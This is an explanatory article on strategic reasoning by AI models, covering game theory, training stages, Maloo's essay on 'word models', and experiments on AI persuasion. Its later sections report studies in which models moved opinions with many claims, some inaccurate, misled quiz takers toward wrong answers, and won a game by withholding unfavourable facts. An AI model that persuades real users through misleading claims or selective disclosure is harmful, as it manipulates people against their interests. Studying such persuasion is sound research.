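# Strategic Reasoning by AI Assistants Among Other Agents: Persuasive Text and Effective Action

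## Background: incentives, hidden information and how language models are trained

Strategic reasoning means choosing an action when the result also depends on what others do, and they have their own aims. Buyers, sellers, card players and diplomats all reason this way. AI assistants now do some of this too, when people use them to haggle over prices, place trades, play games or argue a case. These assistants run on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more text. A model can describe a strategic situation well and still make a poor move in it, so evaluations need to measure its descriptions and its moves separately. Most of the vocabulary for doing so comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices that affect one another.

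### Choices that depend on other people's choices

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry compares kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it. The kicker only needs to know the rock's weight, the slope and how firmly the ground holds the rock, because the rock has no interests and does nothing to help or thwart the kick. A person who sees the kick coming will dodge or hit back, and their choice depends partly on what they expect the kicker to do next.

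Game theorists describe such a situation as a game, which consists of the players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff for every player under every combination of actions. A payoff is a number for how much a player prefers an outcome, so it can cover safety or pride as well as money. An incentive is a difference in payoffs that makes one action more attractive to a player than another. Changing the payoffs can therefore change behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of armies that shoot deserters, which makes running away at least as bad for a soldier as staying to fight.

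In chess, both players see the whole board. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, classes it as a game of perfect information, one in which all players know everything relevant. Poker is a game of imperfect information because players cannot see each other's cards. Those cards are a hidden state, meaning facts that affect the outcome but that a player cannot observe. Most dealings between people resemble poker. For example, a seller knows the lowest price they would accept but the buyer does not, and the buyer has an incentive not to reveal the highest price they would pay. Games with simultaneous moves also have imperfect information, even if nothing else is hidden, because neither player can see the move the other is making.

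A player who cannot observe the hidden state can still hold a belief about it, which here means only a set of probabilities. A buyer who thinks there is a 70% chance that the seller will accept £6,000 has a belief in this sense, and so does a program that stores that probability as 0.7. Having such a belief does not imply consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) separates four kinds of uncertainty, all of which a negotiator may well face: uncertainty about the payoffs, about the moves already made, about what the other players will do and about what they are thinking.

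### Rock-paper-scissors, worked through

Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example of how the remaining terms fit together. In this example, a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

| Reply | Against rock (1/2) | Against paper (1/4) | Against scissors (1/4) | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
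| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | +0.25 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.25 |

Paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so it gains an average of 0.25 per round. This makes it the best response, meaning the action with the highest expected payoff (the average weighted by probability) given a belief about what the others will do. Playing rock or scissors some of the time would lower the average.

A player usually forms this belief by watching the opponent. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) gives the example of an opponent who, over 100 rounds, plays rock 25 times, paper 60 times and scissors 15 times. If those counts reflect the true probabilities, scissors is the best response, with an average payoff of 0.35 per round. Counts can mislead, though. An opponent who cycles through rock, paper and scissors in a fixed order will show equal counts, but a player who notices the order can win every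 round.

A player who doesn't want to rely on a belief about the opponent can use a mixed strategy, a plan that chooses among actions at random with set probabilities. If the player gives each move a probability of one third, the average result is zero whatever the opponent does. The player could even announce the plan in advance, as Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don’t Always Use It* points out, and the opponent could not benefit from knowing it. When both players use this plan, they are in a Nash equilibrium (named after the mathematician John Nash), a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. However, equal random play also averages zero against the rock-heavy opponent, so the player gives up the 0.25.

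Always playing paper collects the 0.25, but only while the opponent stays put. An opponent who notices and switches to scissors wins every round, and the paper player's payoff drops to −1. Exploitability measures this danger. Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, define it for a two-player game as

exploitability(σ) = v(BR(σ), σ) − v*

where σ is the strategy under examination, BR(σ) is the opponent's best response to it, v is the opponent's expected payoff when the two meet, and v* is what the opponent would get at equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors v* is zero. Always playing paper therefore has an exploitability of 1, the rock-heavy strategy has 0.25, and equal random play has 0.

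A player can compromise by tossing a coin each round, playing paper on heads and a random move on tails. This wins an average of 0.125 per round against the rock-heavy opponent and loses an average of at most 0.5 against any opponent. How much the player should lean toward paper depends on how sure they are that the opponent still favors rock. Suppose the only other possibility is that the opponent has already switched to scissors for good. Always playing paper then has a positive expected score only if the player is more than 80% sure that the opponent hasn't switched, because at 80% the expected gain (0.8 × 0.25) equals the expected loss (0.2 × 1).

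In equilibrium, a player may choose some options more often than others. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a fugitive must cross a river by one of three bridges while an armed pursuer waits at one of them. The first bridge is safe, falling rocks make the second 10% deadly, and cobras make the third 20% deadly. The pursuer can work out any good reason for picking a particular bridge, so the two could second-guess each other forever. A mixed strategy avoids this. If the pursuer cares only about whether the fugitive dies, the fugitive should take the safe bridge about 30% of the time, the rocky bridge 33% and the cobra bridge 37%, and will then survive about 60% of the time wherever the pursuer waits. The fugitive takes the cobra bridge most often because the pursuer gains least by guarding it.

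Random play does not protect a player from exploitation if the probabilities are wrong. Kuhn poker is a simplified form of poker with three cards and an opening stake of 1. *BluffJAX* (2026) reports that a player who chooses every action with equal probability in this game has an exploitability of 0.4583 per hand.

Hidden information also breaks the method computers used to master chess. A chess program looks several moves ahead and assigns a value to each position it reaches. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the poker program Pluribus, use rock-paper-scissors to show why this fails. If the program assumes that the opponent plays the equilibrium strategy, every move has a value of zero, and the program may as well always play rock. The opponent can then switch to paper, and the value of rock falls to −1. A move's value depends on how often the player makes it, so it cannot be determined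 by evaluating a single position.

Equilibrium play is guaranteed to be safe only in two-player zero-sum games, in which whatever one player wins the other loses, and only if the rules favour neither side. The guarantee no longer holds when there is a third player, or when the parties have a gain to share, as in most bargaining. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many equilibria, and players who each work one out alone will probably not end up evenly spaced.

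### Theory of mind

How well a best response works depends on the accuracy of the belief behind it, and a belief about another person usually starts from what that person wants and knows. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend, and to use it. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, describe the classic test. Sally puts a marble in a basket, and someone moves it to a box without her seeing. She will look for it in the basket, because she still believes it is there. The researchers note that a rule of thumb, that people look for things where they last saw them, gives the same answer without any thought about beliefs.

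That test requires only a prediction. Anyone who knows that a friend loves animals and hates cooking, for example, can predict that she won't order veal at a restaurant. To persuade her to go vegan, the everyday case that Moore and colleagues use, someone must also foresee how each remark would change her beliefs and what she would then do. Facts about farming may move her, but a long recipe will probably put her off. A persuader who doesn't yet know what she cares about has to find out first, by asking or by watching how she responds. Moore and colleagues call this use of the ability "planning theory of mind".

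Strategic settings call for both predicting what other agents will do and influencing it. For example, a poker player tries to predict whether an opponent will fold, and also chooses a bet that makes folding more likely.

### How developers make an assistant

Developers train an assistant in stages, and each stage rewards something different. "Reward" here loosely means that training adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

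Pretraining teaches a model to predict text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as maximising the sum of log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁), the log-probability of each token given the k tokens before it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes billions or trillions of examples and weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Text on that scale includes a lot of haggling and poker commentary. But the next token in the training text is the same whatever the model predicts, so the data never reacts to the model. Some critics argue that this leaves models weak against live opponents.

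A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning, developers therefore train it further on instructions paired with good responses and reward it for matching those responses. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the later stages of training, describes the result as answers "in the right shape".

Preference tuning rewards responses that human or AI raters prefer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, people rank them, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. They then train the assistant to score well with the reward model, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains a shorter method, direct preference optimization,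 which skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the comparisons.

Preference tuning does produce answers that people prefer. People preferred the answers of InstructGPT, an early model trained with human feedback, to those of much larger models that had only a prompt to guide them. However, the rater judges a piece of text. If the text is an opening offer in a negotiation, the rater scores how good the offer looks, typically before any seller has answered it.

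Outcome-based training rewards the result of an action, regardless of how the text reads. In its most common form, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a task and a program checks the attempt. van Duijn and colleagues give the example of a checker that returns +1 or −1 for a mathematical answer. Similarly, the score can be based on winning in a game or on profit in a simulated sale. This method reshapes the attempts a model already makes and, as *What Broke & Why* stresses, cannot reinforce one the model never makes. A model that never bluffs in training will not learn from this reward that bluffing works. Unlike the correctness of a mathematical answer, a win also depends on the opponent.

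Not every model goes through all of these stages. Developers often skip preference tuning when they train for agent work or for reasoning with checkable answers, according to *What Broke & Why*.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, its chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. This uses more computing power per question, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits the approach with particular gains in mathematics, coding and science.

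An agent acts, observes the effect and adjusts what it does next. Van Duijn and colleagues divide such an agent into the language model and a harness (also called scaffolding), the ordinary code that builds the prompts, keeps the records and calls outside tools. In a negotiation, the harness might pass the other party's message to the model, extract the offer from the model's reply, send it and wait for an answer. The other party sees only what the harness sends. If the harness also logs the chain of thought, researchers can check whether the offer follows from the reasoning.

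## The argument that good writing is not the same as a good move

Preference tuning rewards text that raters like, but the other party in a negotiation may react differently to the same text. In *Experts Have World Models. LLMs Have Word Models*, Ankit Maloo, who works on reinforcement learning for agents, argues that this gap leaves language models weak wherever other people have their own aims. The essay, published in the AI newsletter Latent Space in February 2026, starts from a disagreement between experts and outsiders. A startup founder thinks a model's legal brief looks like a lawyer's work, but a trial lawyer sees where the other side will attack it.

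### The message to Priya

Maloo's main example is an invented office message. Someone three weeks into a new job needs the lead designer, Priya, to review some mockups, and Priya has a reputation for being overloaded. ChatGPT drafts a friendly message asking her to look at the files when she has a moment, and adds that there is "no rush at all". A friend who works in finance calls the draft perfect because it is polite and respects Priya's time.

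A coworker who has been at the company for three years advises against sending the message. Priya sorts her requests by urgency, so she will take "no rush" as permission to put this one below fifteen others with real deadlines. She will also avoid it because "take a look" could mean ten minutes or two hours. The coworker would ask for 15 minutes before Friday and name the one design problem that is holding up the work.

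The friend judged how the message reads, while the coworker started from a belief about Priya's hidden state (her workload and how she handles it) and looked for the best response to that. The distinction is useful, but the example stops before Priya answers, so the coworker's verdict is only a prediction. SecretDreams, a reader on the discussion site Hacker News, argued that people seldom take "not urgent" at face value and predicted instead that Priya would recognise a polite newcomer who needs help.

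Studies of real requests don't settle the matter. *You don't need to answer right away* (Giurge and Bohns, 2021) reports eight experiments with 4,004 participants on non-urgent work emails that arrive outside working hours. Receivers overestimated how quickly senders expected a reply, so a gentle message may create more pressure than its writer intends. *Procrastination and the non‐monotonic effect of deadlines on task completion* (Knowles, Servátka and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which people were invited to fill in an online survey that earned a donation for charity, with a deadline of one week, one month or none. The response was highest with no deadline and lowest with a month, apparently because people took the longer deadline as permission to procrastinate. A charity survey is not a colleague's request, and Friday is much closer than a month away, so the coworker may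 still be right about Priya, but nobody can tell which message would work better just by reading them.

The example also doesn't separate ability from information. The coworker has had three years to learn Priya's habits, and the essay doesn't include what the new employee told ChatGPT about her. If the prompt left out her workload, the draft is weak evidence that the model reasons badly about people. A fair comparison would give the model and the coworker the same facts.

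### The argument as five premises

The essay's general argument comes down to five premises:

1. Developers grade models on text in isolation, not on how other people react to it.
2. Experts rarely write down the knowledge that matters most against an opponent, so models cannot get it from text.
3. A model does not notice that a counterpart (the other party) is probing it, so it cannot adapt.
4. The model is therefore predictable, and a counterpart can exploit it.
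5. Greater intelligence alone will not fix this.

Probing here means making a move to learn from the reaction. A negotiator might open with an extreme price, suggest a deadline to see how the other side reacts, or casually ask what alternatives the other side has. According to Maloo, a skilled human notices the probing and starts giving misleading signals. A model instructed to negotiate aggressively will instead negotiate that way consistently, until the counterpart has found the pattern.

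Maloo lists four steps a model would have to perform reliably to avoid this. It must detect that the situation is strategic, even when it looks friendly; identify the people involved and what each wants; simulate how they will interpret its move and adapt to it; and choose an action that stays good across their plausible reactions. For the message to Priya, the model would have to recognise that the request competes with others for her time, work out that she wants to clear urgent work first, predict how she will read "no rush", and find words that get an answer whether she is a little busy or swamped.

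The last step requires the caution of a rock-paper-scissors player who plays paper only some of the time, because a best response to a single belief is not enough.

Maloo thinks that good prompting can get a model through every step except detecting that the situation is strategic. Researchers can easily test this by giving a model the same task twice, once with an added sentence saying that the other party has its own aims. If the sentence removes most of the errors, the model already had the knowledge and failed to apply it. However, Maloo also writes that a model that recognises a strategic situation still lacks the causal knowledge to handle it. This is hard to reconcile with the first claim, and if it is true, the extra sentence would help only a little.

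### Does training ignore reactions?

The first premise describes preference tuning fairly well. A rater with the coworker's experience could mark down "no rush", so ratings can reflect how readers react. But the rating then depends on the rater's guess about the reader's reaction, and such guesses are not very reliable. *I understand your perspective* (2026) notes that much of the research on persuasive language models measures how persuasive people perceive a text to be. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) reports that perceived and actual effectiveness are only weakly related.

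Even if the readers who rate a message higher are also the ones it persuades more, the less persuasive of two messages can get the higher average rating. Suppose three people read message A, rate it 6, 7 and 8 out of 10, and shift their opinions by 1, 2 and 3 points respectively. Three others read message B, rate it 5, 6 and 7, and shift by 2, 3 and 4 points. A has the higher average rating (7 against 6), but B has the larger average effect (3 points against 2).

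AI raters are also a problem because they are swayed by different features of a text than people are. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared how people and eight language models judged replies to an original post. Definite, confident wording was associated with more persuasion among people (an odds ratio of 1.07, where 1 means no association), but not reliably among the models. Inclusive wording was associated with less persuasion among the models (0.90), but not reliably among people. A developer who used these models as raters would therefore push an assistant away from inclusive wording, even though it does no harm with human readers.

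Developers can also train on the reactions themselves. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, did this at Meta for a tool that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. They collected pairs of past ads that differed only in wording and marked the one with the higher click-through rate (clicks as a share of views) as better. They trained a reward model on these pairs, then trained a small language model to score well with it. In a ten-week trial in 2024, they randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either this model or one that had only learned to imitate selected ads. Advertisers with the click-trained model had a click-through rate of about 3.3%, compared with 3.1% for the other group, a relative gain of 6.7% (p = 0.03).

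So the first premise is false as a statement about all training, and outcome-based training has become common. But the trial doesn't show that a model learns more from clicks than from raters, because none of the advertisers got a model with preference tuning on the same task. The trial also had no opponent. The model learned from one fixed batch of old data, and people who see an ad are not trying to outwit the model.

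Maloo anticipates the objection in a footnote, pointing out that a developer can't know whether an email was right until the negotiation closes. But clicks arrive quickly and in huge numbers. A narrower premise still holds, namely that developers have done less training on outcomes that depend on a live opponent than on outcomes a program can check.

### How much is missing from text?

Maloo supports the second premise with the example of an investor who publishes a thesis about the market but leaves out how much they staked, how they timed their trades to hide their intentions, and what they would do if the thesis proved wrong the next day. The investor has a reason to omit these details, so more text of the same kind wouldn't supply them.

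But text records many consequences as well as moves. Court judgments report which arguments failed, poker players publish the betting from entire hands, and memoirs describe negotiations from the inside, often once secrecy no longer matters. In Maloo's own example, the coworker's knowledge about busy people is supposedly unwritten, yet the essay states it in a few sentences, and much workplace advice makes the same points.

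Readers on Hacker News argued over whether a model that learns from text can have a world model, an internal representation of how the world works. Some said that text is only a lossy record of what people know, while others said that nothing could keep producing coherent text without a world model. The newsletter's editor held that language models can have world models but acquire them very inefficiently. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* quotes an expert who thinks that a language model already has a very good one.

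A model can learn general knowledge from its training text, such as that overloaded people put off vague requests, but not local knowledge, such as how Priya handles such requests. A human newcomer lacks that local knowledge too, so both have to ask someone or watch what she does, which is the kind of information-gathering that Moore and colleagues include in planning theory of mind. If models do badly even when the prompt contains the local facts, that would support Maloo, but if they do badly only without those facts, the problem is how they gather information.

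### Probing and predictability

The third premise is partly wrong about how models work. Maloo writes that a model does not observe probing as it happens, but the harness normally sends the model the conversation so far with each new message. If a counterpart suggests a deadline, drops it and then asks about rival offers, all of this is in the model's input when it writes its next reply. The model's weights stay the same during the conversation, but its replies can still change, and testing is needed to show whether they change in a useful way.

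There is some evidence that models can use such a record. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) reports that two Gemini 3 models did so in Google DeepMind's tests with Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify hidden werewolves through talk and votes. The models reportedly compared players' public claims with their votes over several rounds and picked out inconsistencies. This is a company's description of its own models, and it gives no success rate. Catching a liar is also a different task from noticing that you are being tested.

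Maloo's worry applies more strongly across separate conversations. A buyer who has haggled with the same assistant fifty times will know its habits, while the assistant may begin each conversation with no record of the others. That knowledge will also work against every copy of the model with the same instructions.

Even so, a model that never adapts is not necessarily exploitable. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, opponents can't exploit a player who always chooses among the three moves at random with equal probability. Pluribus, the poker program that Maloo treats as the standard, protected itself by balancing its play across all the hands it might hold. Failing to adapt is therefore dangerous only when the fixed strategy is poor. Balanced play offers no such protection in bargaining, so adapting matters more there.

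Maloo expects the fixed strategy to be poor. The essay predicts that models will give ground to aggressive opening positions, read ambiguity charitably and take bluffs at face value. Maloo concedes in another footnote that people do all of these things too, but replies that people learn from being exploited over a career. The relevant comparison is therefore between what a practised opponent gains against a model and what they gain against a person in the same role.

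One result gives Maloo some support. In the experiment reported in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), the model became less persuasive as the session went on, while the human persuaders' effectiveness held steady. The researchers suggest that participants became attuned to the model's style. But growing resistant to a style is a mild form of adaptation, far short of profiting from that style.

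A good average record would not rule out serious weaknesses either. AIhub's *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (2020) describes game-playing agents that did well against ordinary opponents but extremely badly against opponents that researchers had trained to beat them. These opponents did not look dangerous to human observers, so testers would have struggled to find the weakness by hand. The losing agents had themselves been trained on outcomes, through reinforcement learning, so Maloo's proposed remedy of training on outcomes is probably not enough unless it includes opponents who look for weaknesses.

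### Would a more intelligent model do better?

The fifth premise is the hardest to test, because developers usually improve several things at once. A new model may be larger, reason for longer and have had more outcome-based training. If it negotiates better, a critic can credit the training and keep the premise. To separate these causes, researchers would have to vary a model's size or reasoning time while keeping the kind of training the same.

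Comparing games gives a rougher test. Kelly reports a significant improvement at chess from the Gemini 2.5 generation to Gemini 3. Maloo would expect that, since both players see the whole board. If the premise is right, gains in poker and negotiation should be much smaller unless the training also changes.

### Is coding like chess?

Maloo exempts "chess-like" work from the argument, meaning work in which a model can look for the right answer without a theory of mind. Maloo's clearest example is writing code, where the rules are fixed, tests can check the result, and nobody is trying to defeat the programmer. Mathematical proof, translation and invoice matching are also chess-like. The distinction doesn't depend on difficulty. Maloo notes that proving theorems is hard and negotiating a salary is easy, yet only the negotiation resembles poker.

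Programmers on Hacker News objected. One, notnullorvoid, argued that code does have a hidden state, which is its future requirements, and an adversary, who is whoever has to change the code later. Another, measurablefunc, pointed out that programming has no finite set of rules and no win condition. Maloo answered the first objection by pointing to the essay's statement that many fields are like chess in their technical core and like poker in daily practice. After rereading the passage, notnullorvoid agreed.

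The comparison is still a little confusing because it merges hidden information with the presence of an opponent. Chess has an opponent but no hidden information, and a coding task with complete tests has neither. Some programming has hidden information but no opponent. In *Tacit knowledge and domain expertise in a world of LLMs*, Belshaw quotes Aaron Brethorst's example of an engineer new to medical billing who accepts a rule from an AI agent. The rule compiles and passes the engineer's tests, but it is expensively wrong. Future requirements are also hidden and may surprise a programmer, but nobody changes them to make the programmer fail.

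Code can also be tested by how well it does against an opponent, instead of only by whether it passes a fixed set of tests. In the Hacker News thread *Advancing AI Benchmarking with Game Arena*, a member of the team behind the coding benchmark SWE-bench describes CodeClash, in which programs written by different models play games such as poker against each other.

### Evidence that would decide the matter

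Each premise implies something that researchers can observe.

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Grading text in isolation produces weak moves | Text that raters prefer does no better with live counterparts, and training on their reactions does | Models with preference tuning alone match outcome-trained models against live counterparts |
| Text lacks the knowledge that matters | Models mispredict reactions even when the prompt contains the relevant facts | Models predict reactions as well as experienced people who have the same facts |
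| Models do not notice probing | Earlier probes in a conversation make no difference to a model's later moves | Models change their play after probes and get better results by doing so |
| Models are predictable and exploitable | Practised opponents gain more against models than against people in the same role | Practised opponents gain no more against models than against people |
| Greater intelligence alone is not enough | With the same kind of training, more capable models improve at chess but hardly at poker or bargaining | With the same kind of training, more capable models improve at all three |

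## Persuading people without modelling them

Maloo's critique implies that polished text will often fail once other people react to it. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly for persuasion, because they can measure someone's views before and after they talk to a model. The models persuade very well, but it is much less clear that they do this by working out what the listener knows or wants.

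### How far a conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. The 76,977 participants, all UK adults, each chatted with one of 19 language models, which argued for one of 707 political positions. They rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people about 9 points toward the position. Talking to GPT-4o moved people 41% further than reading a 200-word message by the same model, and between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

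Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes a separate experiment that moved voters in three countries toward the candidate they liked less. Those participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined earlier comparisons of models with people and found no significant overall difference in persuasiveness (g = 0.02, or one fiftieth of a standard deviation). The individual results varied a lot, and the choice of model, the design of the conversation and the topic area together explained about 82% of the variation between studies.

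*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and Gallotti, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated online against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received demographic data about the participant. When GPT-4 had this data, it was more persuasive than human opponents in 64.4% of the comparisons that weren't tied, and the odds that a participant would agree with it more after the debate were 81.2% higher than with a human opponent. Without the data, the odds were 21.3% higher, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.31), according to the study's preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024).

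*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* reports an experiment in which quiz takers earned money for correct answers to ten two-choice questions. Human persuaders were told to argue for either the right or the wrong answer, and earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for. Quiz takers chose the answer that Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right, compared with 62.4% when a person argued for the wrong answer and 55.1% when Claude did. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was not significantly more persuasive overall than the human persuaders.

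Claude became less persuasive over the session, which cut its initial 13-point lead by about one point per question. This was mostly because quiz takers became harder to mislead. After they had confidently kept the right answer despite Claude's argument, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The researchers found no such drop with human persuaders. Part of Claude's advantage therefore lasts only until the listener has a reason to distrust the model.

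Online workers are fairly weak opponents, even with bonuses. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used much stronger ones, including four world champion debaters. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Effect of the human persuaders (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
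|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI still led by 4.1 points. But at a follow-up five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

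### Facts matter more than tailoring

The 2025 UK study varied several features of the models separately. The table shows the starting values and how much each feature added. Most of the starting values appear in the version that Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science*.

| Change | Gain (points) | Starting effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in pretraining | 1.6 | 10.6 |
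| A newer version of GPT-4o with different tuning | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| A reward model picks each reply (open models) | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| A reward model picks each reply (commercial models) | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Personal data about the listener | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The reward model in this study predicted how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion, and the system sent the best of at least 12 candidates. The researchers also trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, but this produced no significant gain. These results fit Maloo's view that reactions provide information that finished text does not, although the gain for commercial models was small.

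In the UK study, personal data increased the effect by only about 5%. That is hard to reconcile with the debate experiment, in which GPT-4 had a significant lead only when it had such data. The UK study was more than eighty times larger, so its estimate deserves more weight. PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality* quotes Salvi as saying that the team found no linguistic sign that personalisation changed how GPT-4 sounded. The data may still have affected which arguments it picked.

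Two of the prompts in the UK study asked for techniques that depend on the listener's outlook. Moral reframing recasts an argument in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing draws on personal experience in a sympathetic conversation. Both prompts did worse than one that told the model to be as persuasive as it could. The prompt that asked for facts and evidence did best.

The comparison with experts helps explain why. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The restriction changed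 length, speed and number of claims together, so it can't show the effect of claims alone. But in an analysis that included both word and claim counts, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion.

The quiz experiment suggested a different cause, namely extremely confident words such as "completely" and "totally". That doesn't explain the result of the expert comparison, where the AI used fewer such words than people did and still won.

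When models made more claims, those claims were often less accurate. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but for the newer GPT-4o, only 62% were accurate with the facts-and-evidence prompt, compared with 78% with other prompts. False claims don't seem to be what persuades people, since one model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make up information. Accuracy probably falls because a model that has to supply dozens of claims runs short of good ones. Listeners' suspicions gave them little protection. In the expert comparison, their sense that a persuader had lied had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

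### Changing what people do

A shift on a 100-point scale is only a change in stated opinion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested 14,779 people with real petitions, which participants signed with their name and email address. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

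The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The prompt to use facts about the issue was among the best of eight at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures (16.2 points). A prompt that let the model combine all the techniques got the most signatures (23.7 points). The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, but produced signatures mainly among people who already did. A persuader could therefore gain in principle from finding out whether someone already supports the cause, though the gain looks modest in practice, since even the worst prompt worked well.

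The AI also persuaded people to donate more than professional fundraisers did. In the last experiment of the expert comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

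So persuasive text can work on real people, at least when researchers pay them to stay in the conversation. But a persuader in these experiments could do well without learning anything about the reader, because if it makes 37 claims, one of them will probably suit that person.

### A game in which saying everything loses

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind*, designed a game to rule out that approach. A persuader and a target discuss three proposals, for example three policies on language models. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect each of three things, such as safety, speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects and wants the target to choose proposal A. The target knows only five of the effects and has its own likes and dislikes.

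The target is a scripted program. It scores each proposal by adding a point for every effect it is set to favor and subtracting one for every effect it is set to oppose. It picks the proposal with the highest score and keeps its earlier choice if there is a tie. It answers questions truthfully, gives no information unless asked, and treats everything it is told about the proposals as true.

Suppose the target likes safety, speed and trust equally. It does not yet know that A speeds up development, that C reduces safety, or that B improves both speed and trust. The scores might then change as follows:

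| Proposal | At first | After the facts about A and C | After all four facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The target starts out favouring C. If it hears only the fact about A, then A and C are level and it stays with C. If it hears everything, it picks B. The persuader wins by disclosing the facts about A and C and keeping quiet about B, which takes four steps:

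1. Ask what the target already knows.
2. Ask what it likes and dislikes.
3. Work out which missing facts would put A ahead.
4. Disclose those facts and no others that matter.

In the "hidden" condition, the persuader has to ask about the target's knowledge and preferences. In the "shown" condition, its screen displays them, so it can win with a single message.

Disclosing facts at random rarely works. Two of the nine facts are necessary, two ruin the plan and five make no difference. The chance of winning after n random disclosures, with repeats allowed, is

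P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both ruinous facts, and the bracket is the chance of disclosing both necessary ones, given that the persuader has avoided the ruinous ones. The result peaks at 7.5%, when n is 6.

### How people and models did

The 2025 study compared 124 people with several models, chiefly OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview. In the 2026 follow-up, Moore and colleagues tested a later OpenAI model, o3, and added two experiments with human targets. In one, the targets played a role with assigned preferences and earned a bonus for choosing well. In the other, they used their own preferences, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

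| Target | Persuader | Hidden | Shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | People | 29% | 22% |
| Program | o1-preview | about 18% | 78% |
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| People with assigned preferences | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with assigned preferences | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with their own preferences | People | 37% | 54% |
| People with their own preferences | o3 | 43% | 94% |

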